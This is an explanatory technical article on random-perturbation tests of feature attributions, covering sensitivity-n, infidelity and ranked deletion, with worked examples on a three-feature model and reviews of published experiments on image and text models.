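# Infidelity, sensitivity-n and other random-perturbation tests of feature attributions

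## What do these metrics test, and how do they differ from ranked deletion?

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a field in a loan application. The number represents the feature's contribution to the output, and is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it held the output down. Researchers have devised dozens of ways to compute these numbers, and the results often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

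Sensitivity-n and infidelity both treat an attribution as a set of predictions. A pixel's attribution should roughly predict how far the output will move when that pixel changes, and we can check this by running the model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) introduced sensitivity-n in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) generalised it into infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*.

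The output is a single number, the model score. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of the predicted class or the logit, the raw number from which the model computes that probability. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, specify that the class stays fixed when the input changes. If a model classifies a picture as a dog, then as a cat once some pixels are blacked out, the model score is still the score for dog.

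The metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model behaves, whether or not it looks sensible to people. People are poor judges of this. Ancona and colleagues warn that a human inspector will favour a map that matches their expectations over one that reflects the network more closely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows a butterfly photograph in which the attribution also picks out pixels on a leaf. The leaf may well have helped the classifier, even though highlighting it looks like a mistake.

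To say what a feature contributed, we have to define its absence, because a network with a fixed number of inputs can't simply leave one out. The usual substitute is a baseline, a value or a whole input that stands for absence, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. An attribution satisfies completeness if its values sum to the model's score at the input minus its score at the baseline.

### A model with three features

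For example, the model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 has a score of 3 at the input (1, 1, 1). Removing a feature means setting it to its baseline of 0, and there are seven ways to remove at least one feature.

| Features removed | Perturbed input | Model score | Output drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| {2} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| {3} | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
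| {2, 3} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |

Feature 1 affects the output independently of the other features. Features 2 and 3 interact, which means their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, because removing one already makes their product zero.

Six attribution methods appear often in the literature on these metrics. Here is what each computes and the attributions it gives for the small model.

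| Method | The number it gives a feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the model score in that feature, at the input | (2, 1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | That slope multiplied by the feature's value | (2, 1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | The feature's distance from its baseline, times the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion of one feature | The drop in the score when that feature alone goes to its baseline | (2, 1, 1) |
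| Shapley values | The change in the score when the feature switches from baseline to actual value, averaged over all orders of switching | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad | The gradient averaged over many noisy copies of the input | (2, 1, 1) for independent noise with mean zero |

Occlusion's attributions are the first three rows of the removal table. They sum to 4, which is 1 more than the change in the model's output from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), because occlusion attributes the whole product to feature 2 and again to feature 3. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the line between those two points. The slope in x2 equals x3, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line, so feature 2 gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does feature 3. The attributions then sum to 3, as completeness requires. Shapley values give the same split, because feature 2 adds 1 if feature 3 is already in place and nothing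 otherwise, and feature 3 comes first in half of the orders.

However, completeness fixes the total only relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the model x1·x2 at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). From the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), since only the second feature changes. Both results are correct, because they compare the same input with different baselines.

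### Local and baseline-oriented attributions

Gradient and gradient times input agree in the table above only because every feature equals 1. In general they are in different units and can rank the features in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which ranks the second investment higher because an extra dollar there adds more to the final capital. If the investor started with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), which ranks the first higher because it supplied most of the final 115,000 dollars. (The paper prints 1,000 instead of 10,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.)

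The pair (1.05, 10) is a local attribution, measured in units of output per unit of input. The pair (105,000, 10,000) is a baseline-oriented attribution, measured in units of output, and gives each feature's contribution compared with a baseline of zero. Multiplying a local attribution by the distance between input and baseline turns it into a baseline-oriented one. Ancona and colleagues call baseline-oriented attributions "global", which can be confusing because elsewhere in the field the word describes explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

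Which kind of attribution to use depends on the purpose. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue that slopes show which changes would make an image more or less car-like but, strictly speaking, do not explain why a classifier saw a car in it. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds separately because they capture different aspects of the model. The separation also matters for a test built on prediction, because an attribution in the wrong units gives the wrong predicted change, however good its ranking.

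### The common recipe

Sensitivity-n, infidelity and their relatives all follow four steps.

1. Draw a perturbation from a chosen probability distribution, the perturbation distribution. It may remove a random set of features, or add a little noise to all of them.
2. Compute the predicted change. With a baseline-oriented attribution, add up the numbers of the removed features. With a local one, multiply each number by the amount its feature moved, and add up the products.
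3. Run the model on the perturbed input and subtract the result from the original score. This is the observed change.
4. Repeat for many draws and compare the two series.

Suppose a random draw removes features 2 and 3 from the small model's input. Occlusion predicts a drop of 1 + 1 = 2, integrated gradients predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the observed drop is 1. If the draw removes only feature 2, the observed drop is still 1, but now occlusion correctly predicts 1 and integrated gradients predicts 0.5. Which method scores better therefore depends on how often each kind of removal is drawn, and whoever chooses the perturbation distribution decides that.

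DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, runs a catalogue of explanation metrics that groups sensitivity-n and infidelity with several close relatives and with completeness, treated as a check on a single large perturbation. The metrics in this group differ in what they perturb (all features at once, one feature or a few, or subsets of a fixed size) and in how they compare the predicted and observed changes. Sensitivity-n uses the correlation between them, and infidelity uses the average squared difference. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of integrated gradients, measures infidelity with a typical recent setup of 50 draws of Gaussian noise per image, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This tests the slope of the model close to the image, whereas the small example tests the effect of removing features.

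### Where ranked deletion differs

Ranked deletion is the older test and remains common. In the version for colour images, Samek and colleagues divide an image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and sort the regions by attribution. They then overwrite the regions with random values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and record how far the model's score has fallen after each step. The mean of the drops after 0, 1, 2, … L steps is the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value counts as better. Later authors added the reverse procedure, insertion, which restores features to a blank or blurred input in the same order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve as its faithfulness score.

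Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the attributions, not their values. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) demonstrates this with a heatmap from Score-CAM, an attribution method for image networks. The experimenters multiplied the heatmap's values by a coefficient and passed them through a softmax, a function that turns numbers into positive values that sum to one. As the coefficient grew, the highlighted area shrank from a broad region to a few bright spots. The deletion and insertion scores stayed the same because the order of the pixels did not change.

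Ranked deletion has the same limitation on the small model. Occlusion's (2, 1, 1) and integrated gradients' (2, 0.5, 0.5) both rank feature 1 first and leave the other two tied. If the tie is broken in favour of feature 2, ranked deletion removes {1}, then {1, 2}, then all three features. The drops are 2, 3 and 3 for both methods, and would be the same for the absurd attribution (100, 2, 1). Ranked deletion also never removes {2, 3} alone, where occlusion predicts twice the true drop.

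The other difference is how the perturbed inputs are chosen. Shanklin and colleagues split each metric into the comparisons it makes, the rule that assesses each comparison, and the way it aggregates the results. Infidelity draws its perturbations from a distribution fixed in advance and uses the explanation in the assessment, to predict the change in the score. Ranked deletion uses the explanation to select what to delete, then assesses every explanation by the fall in the score. It therefore tests two attributions on different altered images, and some of the gap between their curves may come from how the model handles those particular images. With a fixed perturbation distribution, both can be tested on the same images, which also saves computing time because one set of model runs serves every candidate. Both kinds of test still feed the model altered inputs, so both must address the concern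 that these inputs are unlike its training data.

The two approaches can rank attributions in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features and a score of 20, in which removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. If the perturbations remove one feature at a time, the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of zero and (2, 1, 4, 3) has an infidelity of 28. Comprehensiveness, a one-step form of ranked deletion, instead removes each attribution's top two features together. The score falls by 14 for the first attribution, which selects features 1 and 2, and by 19 for the second, which selects features 3 and 4. Comprehensiveness therefore favors the attribution that got every single-feature drop wrong. The disagreement arises partly because the perturbations never remove two features at once. If they included pairs, infidelity would have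 detected the first attribution's error on features 3 and 4, where it predicts a drop of 3 instead of 19. But the disagreement doesn't require an exotic model, since this one's score never falls when a feature switches on.

Ranked deletion remains a reasonable test of a ranking, which is often all that a reader takes from a heatmap. It also applies to more attribution methods, because a prediction test needs attributions with a sign and, if the scoring rule is squared error, the right scale. Many saliency maps have neither. The classic version takes the absolute value of the gradient, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. It makes little sense to use such a map to predict a change in the model's output.

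Ranked deletion can give ambiguous results even for what it is designed to measure. Ancona and colleagues ran it on a network that had classified a handwritten zero. At first, deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the score more than deleting those that integrated gradients ranked highest. After about 20 deletions, the order reversed. They took this reversal as a sign that occlusion describes each pixel in isolation while integrated gradients better captures pixels acting together, and they devised sensitivity-n to check this systematically.

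### Three things called "sensitivity"

The name sensitivity-n invites confusion, because two other ideas in the same literature share the word.

Sensitivity(a) is an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, which a method either satisfies or violates. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature, and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom. In their example, a function of one variable rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the slope at the input is zero, so the attribution is also zero. Any method with completeness satisfies the axiom, because the attribution to the one changed feature must equal the whole difference in output.

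An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if the attributions of any n features add up to the drop in the model's output when those features are removed. Sensitivity-n is also the name of the correlation that measures how nearly a method meets this condition, with higher values being better.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues define alongside infidelity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves within a small radius. It measures stability, and lower values are better. It doesn't compare the explanation with the model's output, so an explanation that gives the same numbers for every input gets a perfect score of zero. Some papers shorten the name to "sensitivity". *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), for example, uses the word for the robustness of attributions, with lower values better. A results column headed only "sensitivity" can therefore refer to either of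 two unrelated metrics, max-sensitivity, where lower is better, or sensitivity-n, where higher is better.

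## How does sensitivity-n work, and what did it show about attribution methods?

The handwritten zero that prompted sensitivity-n came from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digits, and the model was a small convolutional network. Integrated gradients gave high attributions to the blank space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. The deletion curves for the two methods crossed after about 20 pixels, so they did not show which map was better. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to prefer the integrated-gradients map, because it is less scattered and a blank middle is a good clue that a digit is a zero.

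They explain the crossover by redundancy among the blank pixels. When one changes, plenty of others still indicate a hole, so occlusion, which changes one pixel at a time, measures little effect. Changing several together lowers the score. The small model's product x2·x3 is the opposite case, since removing either feature has the same effect as removing both. Occlusion therefore understates the group's effect in the digit and overstates it in the product.

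Blank pixels matter here only because of the choice of baseline. The experimenters scaled the images so that background pixels were −1 and strokes were 1, and they replaced removed pixels with 0, which turned blank pixels grey. With a baseline of −1, every blank pixel would have equalled the baseline, so both methods would have given it an attribution of zero, and the two maps could not have disagreed about the middle of the digit.

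### The definition

One picture proves little, so Ancona and colleagues turned the idea into a property of groups of any size. Suppose a model f has N features with attributions R1, …, RN. The attributions satisfy sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of Ri over the features in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero).

The condition must hold for every set of that size, so one exception breaks it. At n = 1, each attribution must equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone. Occlusion defines attributions this way, so it satisfies sensitivity-1. At n = N, the only set contains all the features, and the condition becomes completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies.

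Two further methods in the 2017 comparison satisfy sensitivity-N under certain conditions. DeepLIFT is similar to integrated gradients but takes less computation. It makes one backward pass through the network and replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with that unit's average slope between baseline and input. The attributions sum to the change in output unless the network multiplies its features or hidden values together. The small model does this, and the version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues analyse gives attributions of (2, 1, 1), which sum to 4, although the output changes by 3.

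The other method is ε-LRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the model's score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. It satisfies sensitivity-N if the network has no additive bias terms and every nonlinear unit outputs zero when its input is zero. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, meet the second requirement. In a ReLU network without biases, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, and gradient times input give the same attributions, so all three satisfy sensitivity-N.

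### The small model at n = 1, 2 and 3

The model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 has only three features, so every subset of them can be checked at the input (1, 1, 1). Occlusion gives attributions of (2, 1, 1), and integrated gradients gives (2, 0.5, 0.5).

| n | Features removed | Observed drop | Occlusion's prediction | Integrated gradients' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | {2} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (wrong) |
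| 1 | {3} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (wrong) |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 3 | 3 | 2.5 (wrong) |
| 2 | {1, 3} | 3 | 3 | 2.5 (wrong) |
| 2 | {2, 3} | 1 | 2 (wrong) | 1 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 4 (wrong) | 3 |

For n = 1, 2 and 3, occlusion satisfies only sensitivity-1, and integrated gradients only sensitivity-3. Both fail sensitivity-2, but for each pair of features, exactly one method's attributions add up to the change in output when the pair is removed.

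No other attribution method could fix this, because sensitivity-1 forces the attributions to be (2, 1, 1), which have the wrong total for sensitivity-3. Sensitivity-2 is satisfied by (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the effect of removing each pair of features but is wrong for each feature removed alone and sums to 3.5. So the best attribution for this model depends on how many features we remove. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they examine can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

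### Measuring how nearly the property holds

The equalities fail on real networks, so the practical metric is a correlation. The 2017 procedure for one attribution method and one value of n is as follows.

1. Take an input and draw 100 random sets of n features, with every feature equally likely to be included.
2. For each set, compute the predicted change and the observed change, with zero as the baseline.
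3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 predicted and 100 observed changes. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.
4. Repeat for about a thousand inputs and average the correlations.

The experimenters did this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features and plotted the average correlation against n. Each point on the curve takes about 100,000 runs of the model. They drew the features uniformly to avoid assuming anything about how the features relate to each other, which also lets the metric work on any kind of input. In colour images, they treated each pixel as one feature, adding up its three channels' attributions and setting all three channels to zero together. In text, they treated each word as one feature and removed it by setting the whole vector that represents it inside the network to zero.

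The correlation is a much looser standard than the property. In the small model, both methods get a correlation of 1 at n = 1 and n = 2 despite the errors in the table, because Pearson correlation ignores differences of scale and offset. At n = 3 there is only one set of features to remove, so no correlation can be computed. The correlation therefore can't measure completeness, the one case of sensitivity-n that many methods satisfy exactly.

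A hundred sets is also a small sample, since the 784 pixels in an MNIST image form 306,936 pairs. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) computed the metric 100 times on each of 256 images. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the scores varied far more between runs, relative to their size, than the scores of a variant that removes whole image segments. Gevaert and colleagues explained this by the number of possible subsets, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

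That explanation can't be quite right, because the random error of a correlation depends on the number of draws and the strength of the true correlation, and hardly at all on the size of the pool. With 100 draws and a true correlation near zero, the error is about 0.1 for any image size. More likely, the true correlation is weak when scattered single pixels are removed from a large photograph, so an error of 0.1 is large by comparison. Averaging over a thousand images shrinks this error to about 0.003. Sampling noise therefore has little effect on the averaged curves of 2017, but it can distort the score for one explanation of one photograph.

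### The experiments of 2017

Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with four methods that pass gradients, or something like them, back through the network: gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP. They tested the methods on image classifiers and two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Data | Model | Test accuracy | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
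| MNIST digits | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four types of nonlinear unit | 97.9 to 99.1% | ε-LRP fails with two of the four types |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | A convolutional network | 80.5% | Occlusion's correlation falls as n grows, as in the other tasks |
| ImageNet photographs | Inception V3, a large convolutional network | 95.9% on the 1,000 images used | Gradient-based methods often get the sign wrong |
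| IMDB film reviews | A shallow fully connected network | 87.3% | All methods coincide |
| IMDB film reviews | An LSTM, a recurrent network with multiplicative gates | 87.3% | DeepLIFT departs from integrated gradients |

Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment, although on the simpler models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets. This led to the recommendation to use occlusion to find the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for effects that involve many features together. Part of this result was certain in advance, since occlusion has a perfect correlation at n = 1. The experiments are informative because they show how quickly that correlation falls and whether another method overtakes occlusion.

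The test is also a rather indirect check of the account of the handwritten zero, in which an attribution method picked out neighbouring pixels to delete. Random sets are scattered over the whole image. If the middle of the digit covers 40 of the 784 pixels, a random set of 20 pixels contains about one of them on average, so the combined effect that occlusion missed hardly arises until n is much larger.

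Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave nearly the same results on most tasks, which made DeepLIFT attractive as a faster substitute. The exception was the LSTM, whose gates multiply hidden values together, as the small model multiplies x2 and x3. Ancona and colleagues advise against using this version of DeepLIFT for networks with such multiplications.

ε-LRP failed on MNIST because of how it treats nonlinear units. Where the gradient uses a unit's slope, ε-LRP uses the unit's output divided by its input. The two are equal for a ReLU, but a sigmoid unit outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only 0.25. A few such units can dominate the attribution. Softplus units have the same problem because they output about 0.69 at zero.

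In the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, gradient times input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods. Occlusion's attribution equals the feature's value times the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses the slope at the input instead, so this closeness suggests that the two slopes were similar and that the network was nearly linear in each feature taken alone.

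The two film-review models, a shallow network and an LSTM, both had an accuracy of 87.3%. In the shallow network, all methods gave the same results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. Ancona and colleagues conclude that each word contributed to that network's output independently of its context. The methods disagreed on the LSTM. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model is simple, and on such a model it is no reason to prefer one attribution method to another.

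Their evidence for claims about signs is weaker. They argue that inputs can contain negative evidence, features that hold the score down, because signed attributions reached correlations close to 1 for at least some n. But correlation at a fixed n can't establish signs, since subtracting 1.5 from every attribution in (2, 1, 1) makes two of the three negative and leaves the correlation unchanged. The deletion experiment on the handwritten zero supports the claim better, because removing the pixels with the lowest attributions raised the score. They also report that gradient-based methods on Inception V3 predicted signs poorly and produced heatmaps full of fine-grained noise. But a low correlation shows only that the predictions were poor, not whether the attributions had the wrong signs or the wrong sizes.

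These results come from a handful of networks from 2017, and there is reason to doubt that the rankings of methods hold elsewhere. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several baseline images, on a range of metrics including sensitivity-n. On most of the metrics, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on most ImageNet images but worse on most MNIST images.

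### Sensitivity-n on transformers

Other researchers soon used the metric to test new attribution methods. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) used it to test a method that adds noise inside a network to estimate how much information each image region supplies. Transformers are the more relevant models today. They process an image as a grid of patches, or a text as a series of tokens, and use attention to combine information between them.

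*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) applied sensitivity-n to classifiers of natural images and bone X-rays. Unlike in the 2017 experiments, the features were patches instead of pixels, and the researchers first fine-tuned each classifier to handle missing patches, by training it on randomly masked images to reproduce the original model's predictions. Without fine-tuning, the predictions moved further from the originals as more patches were removed. Fine-tuning makes the observed changes more meaningful, but the model being tested is then a modified copy of the one that made the original predictions.

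Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to single patches, did best when few patches were removed, which agrees with the 2017 result. The best method overall was the paper's own, ViT Shapley, in which a second transformer learns to output approximate Shapley values. Its lead was clearest when many patches were removed. Some of that lead comes from its training, which minimises the squared error of additive predictions over random subsets of patches and so is very close to what sensitivity-n rewards.

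The same experiments give a good reason to keep n fixed. The researchers also computed a correlation over subsets of all sizes at once, which they called faithfulness. On the natural images, most methods scored about 0.70 for the correct class; ViT Shapley scored 0.711 and leave-one-out only 0.140. For the other classes, ViT Shapley scored 0.672, but RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks, fell from 0.704 to −0.681, and LRP fell from 0.705 to −0.680.

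The size of the removed set probably explains this reversal. Removing more patches tends to lower the probability of the correct class and raise those of the other classes. An attribution whose values are all positive predicts a larger drop for a larger set, regardless of which patches have the largest values. It therefore scores well on the correct class and badly on the others, even if it hasn't identified which patches matter. Fixing n removes this effect because all the sets are then the same size.

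More recent benchmarks on transformers tend to use faithfulness correlation, which, like sensitivity-n, compares summed attributions with output drops over random subsets. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image models, both convolutional networks and transformers, and found that the metric barely distinguished between the methods. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found scores indistinguishable from noise in every combination where the metric was defined. A weak signal from scattered perturbations is a more plausible explanation than 14 poor methods, since clear differences appeared in 2022 with whole patches and a fine-tuned classifier.

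For language models, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes close to testing sensitivity-1. It compares each token's integrated-gradients score with the effect of ablating that token, in Gemma-4-E4B-it and in a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token of ten randomly chosen responses. The researchers suspect that most tokens have attributions so small that noise dominates them. Integrated gradients does not guarantee that the two quantities match at n = 1, because its one exact equality is for removing all the tokens at once.

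## How does infidelity work, and which attribution minimises it?

Sensitivity-n tests attributions only on removals of a fixed number of features, and its correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. Yeh and colleagues gave two reasons for replacing it. First, a tester may care about changes other than setting a fixed number of features to zero, such as adding a little noise, choosing among several baselines, or perturbing sets of many sizes in the same test. Second, squared error is easier to optimise than correlation. This lets us calculate the best possible attribution for a given test and see how far existing methods fall short of it.

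### The definition

For a model f, an input x and an attribution φ (the Greek letter phi), infidelity is

INFD(φ, f, x) = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the input, a list of d numbers, and f(x) is the model score.
- I is the perturbation, a random list of d numbers. Entry i is the amount by which feature i goes down, so x − I is the perturbed input.
- φ holds one attribution for each feature.
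- Iᵀφ, read "I transpose phi", is a dot product. It multiplies each feature's attribution by the amount that the feature moved, then adds up the products. This is the predicted change.
- f(x) − f(x − I) is the observed change.
- E[…], read "the expected value of", is the average over all the perturbations that the perturbation distribution can produce.

Infidelity is the average squared error of the attribution's predictions. Zero is a perfect score and there is no upper limit. Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model score, so doubling a model's outputs and its attributions together quadruples the infidelity. Comparing infidelity between two models, or between the logit and the probability of the same model, therefore makes little sense.

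Because I is in the units of the input, φ is a local attribution. To test a baseline-oriented attribution, we replace I with a vector z that has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for each feature left alone. The dot product is then the sum of the removed features' attributions.

The two versions agree for the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where removing a feature changes that feature's value by 1. Suppose all seven removals are equally likely. Occlusion's attribution, (2, 1, 1), is wrong by 1 on two of them, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, so its infidelity is 2/7, or about 0.29. Integrated gradients' attribution, (2, 0.5, 0.5), is wrong by 0.5 on four of them, so its infidelity is 4 × 0.25 / 7 = 1/7, or about 0.14. Integrated gradients scores better here only because infidelity squares the errors. Each method's absolute errors sum to 2, so the two would tie if the metric averaged absolute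 errors instead.

### Deriving the minimiser

The model, the input and the perturbation distribution are fixed, so infidelity depends only on φ. It is the average squared difference between Iᵀφ and the observed change Δ = f(x) − f(x − I). Since Iᵀφ is linear in φ, this average is a bowl-shaped function of φ, and any point where its slope is zero is a minimum.

1. The derivative of E[(Iᵀφ − Δ)²] with respect to φ is 2·E[I(Iᵀφ − Δ)].
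2. At the minimiser φ*, this is zero, so E[I·Iᵀφ*] = E[IΔ].
3. φ* is the same for every draw, so we can take it outside the average: E[IIᵀ]φ* = E[IΔ].
4. If the matrix E[IIᵀ] is invertible, which means that these equations have exactly one solution, then φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹E[IΔ].

Minimising infidelity is ordinary least-squares regression with one row of data per perturbation. The changes to the features are the explanatory variables, the change in the model's output is the outcome, and the attributions are the coefficients.

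IIᵀ is a d-by-d table whose entry for features i and j is the product of their two movements. In the small model, each feature appears in four of the seven removals and each pair of features in two. The drops add up to 11 over the removals that include feature 1, and to 8 for feature 2 and for feature 3. Multiplying everything by 7 to clear the fractions gives

4φ1 + 2φ2 + 2φ3 = 11
2φ1 + 4φ2 + 2φ3 = 8
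2φ1 + 2φ2 + 4φ3 = 8

and the solution is (2.125, 0.625, 0.625).

| Features removed | Observed drop | Minimiser's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2.125 | 0.125 |
| {2} | 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| {3} | 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3.375 | 0.375 |

The squared errors sum to 0.625, so the infidelity is 0.625/7 = 5/56, or about 0.09. This is the lowest infidelity any attribution can reach for this model, input and perturbation distribution. It is above zero because features 2 and 3 interact.

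The minimiser gets all seven predictions wrong, even though its infidelity is less than a third of that of occlusion, which gets five exactly right. The minimiser also fails completeness, because its values sum to 3.375 when the total change is 3. No three values can make all seven predictions correct, so the minimiser is a compromise among them. Occlusion is still the better choice for a reader who wants the exact effect of removing one feature.

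### Why there is no intercept

Most regressions include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. With one, the best fit to the seven removals is (1.875, 0.375, 0.375) plus a constant of 0.5, and the average squared error drops to 3/56. But the constant would mean that the score falls by 0.5 when nothing changes, and an attribution can't include it because it has only one number per feature. Infidelity therefore leaves out the intercept, so that the fit correctly predicts no change when there is no perturbation.

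Pearson correlation has no such restriction, because it ignores offset. The attribution (1.875, 0.375, 0.375) and its positive multiples have the highest correlation with the seven observed drops. So switching from correlation to squared error changes which attribution is best, even when the perturbations are the same.

### The version with integrated gradients

Yeh and colleagues write the minimiser as

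φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹E[IIᵀ·IG(f, x, I)],

where IG(f, x, I) is the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x, before the usual multiplication by each feature's distance. Completeness guarantees that the dot product of I with this average gradient equals the observed change. That turns IIᵀ·IG into IΔ, and the two formulas are the same.

We can picture the minimiser as a blend of integrated gradients, with each perturbation I supplying a baseline x − I. With only one feature, it is an average of the slopes between each baseline and x, weighted by I². For example, suppose f(x) = x² at x = 1, with perturbations of 1 and 0.5 equally likely. The average slope is 1 over the larger perturbation and 1.5 over the smaller one. The larger perturbation has four times the weight, so φ* is 1.1 instead of the plain average, 1.25. In general, when a distribution mixes small and large perturbations,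 infidelity mostly tests the large ones.

Yeh and colleagues note that any vector with the right dot product could replace integrated gradients here, so the minimiser needs only the model's outputs and also applies to models without gradients. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer called the result "the straightforward solution of a quadratic minimization". The algebra is straightforward, but the formula is still useful because several established attribution methods are special cases of it.

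### Which methods are minimisers, and under what conditions

| Perturbation | Minimiser | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A step of size ε in one random feature | The gradient, as ε shrinks to zero | Every feature has some chance of selection, and the model is differentiable at x |
| Removal of one random feature | Occlusion, in baseline-oriented form | Every feature has some chance of selection |
| One fixed move, from the input to a baseline | Any attribution that satisfies completeness, in baseline-oriented form | None, but the minimiser is not unique |
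| Removal of a random set, with probabilities from the Shapley kernel | Shapley values, in baseline-oriented form | Completeness must hold exactly, as a constraint |
| Gaussian noise on all features | SmoothGrad | The noise has mean zero and the same width in both, and the model has no jumps |

In the first two rows, each perturbation moves a single feature and so determines only that feature's attribution. The paper states the gradient result for one feature, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether it requires steps in all of them. It does, because a step in feature 3 gives no information about φ1 or φ2. Occlusion reaches an infidelity of exactly zero in this setting, and so does the gradient in the limit, however strongly the features interact. This is a weakness of the test, which can't detect interactions because it never moves two features together.

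With a fixed baseline, infidelity is the squared difference between the sum of the attributions and the total change in the score, so it is zero if and only if completeness holds. The published proposition covers only one direction, as the same reviewer noticed, but the other follows immediately. For the small model, the attribution (100, −97, 0) sums to 3, so its infidelity is zero. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Yeh and colleagues suggest adding noise to the baseline, which makes the minimiser unique.

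The Shapley row needs the most care. The Shapley kernel gives a set of s features out of d a weight of

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. Yeh and colleagues present these weights as a probability distribution. But the weight for removing all the features has a zero in the denominator, and no probability distribution can give one outcome an infinite weight. The small model shows how much this matters. Its six smaller removals all have a weight of 1/3, and the least-squares fit to those six alone is (2.2, 0.7, 0.7), which sums to 3.6. If we also require the sum to equal 3, the fit becomes (2, 0.5, 0.5), the Shapley values. The infinite weight is therefore shorthand for completeness as a hard constraint, which software can approximate with a very large finite weight. KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, runs this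 weighted regression, and Sarpong and Commey list its agreement with exact Shapley values among the known equivalences between attribution methods.

The matrix E[IIᵀ] also isn't invertible if some feature never changes, as with every black pixel of an MNIST digit when the baseline is black. Yeh and colleagues avoid the problem by solving directly for the baseline-oriented attribution, using the zeros and ones of z in place of the pixel changes. Where that isn't possible, they add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal or use a pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest of the many solutions.

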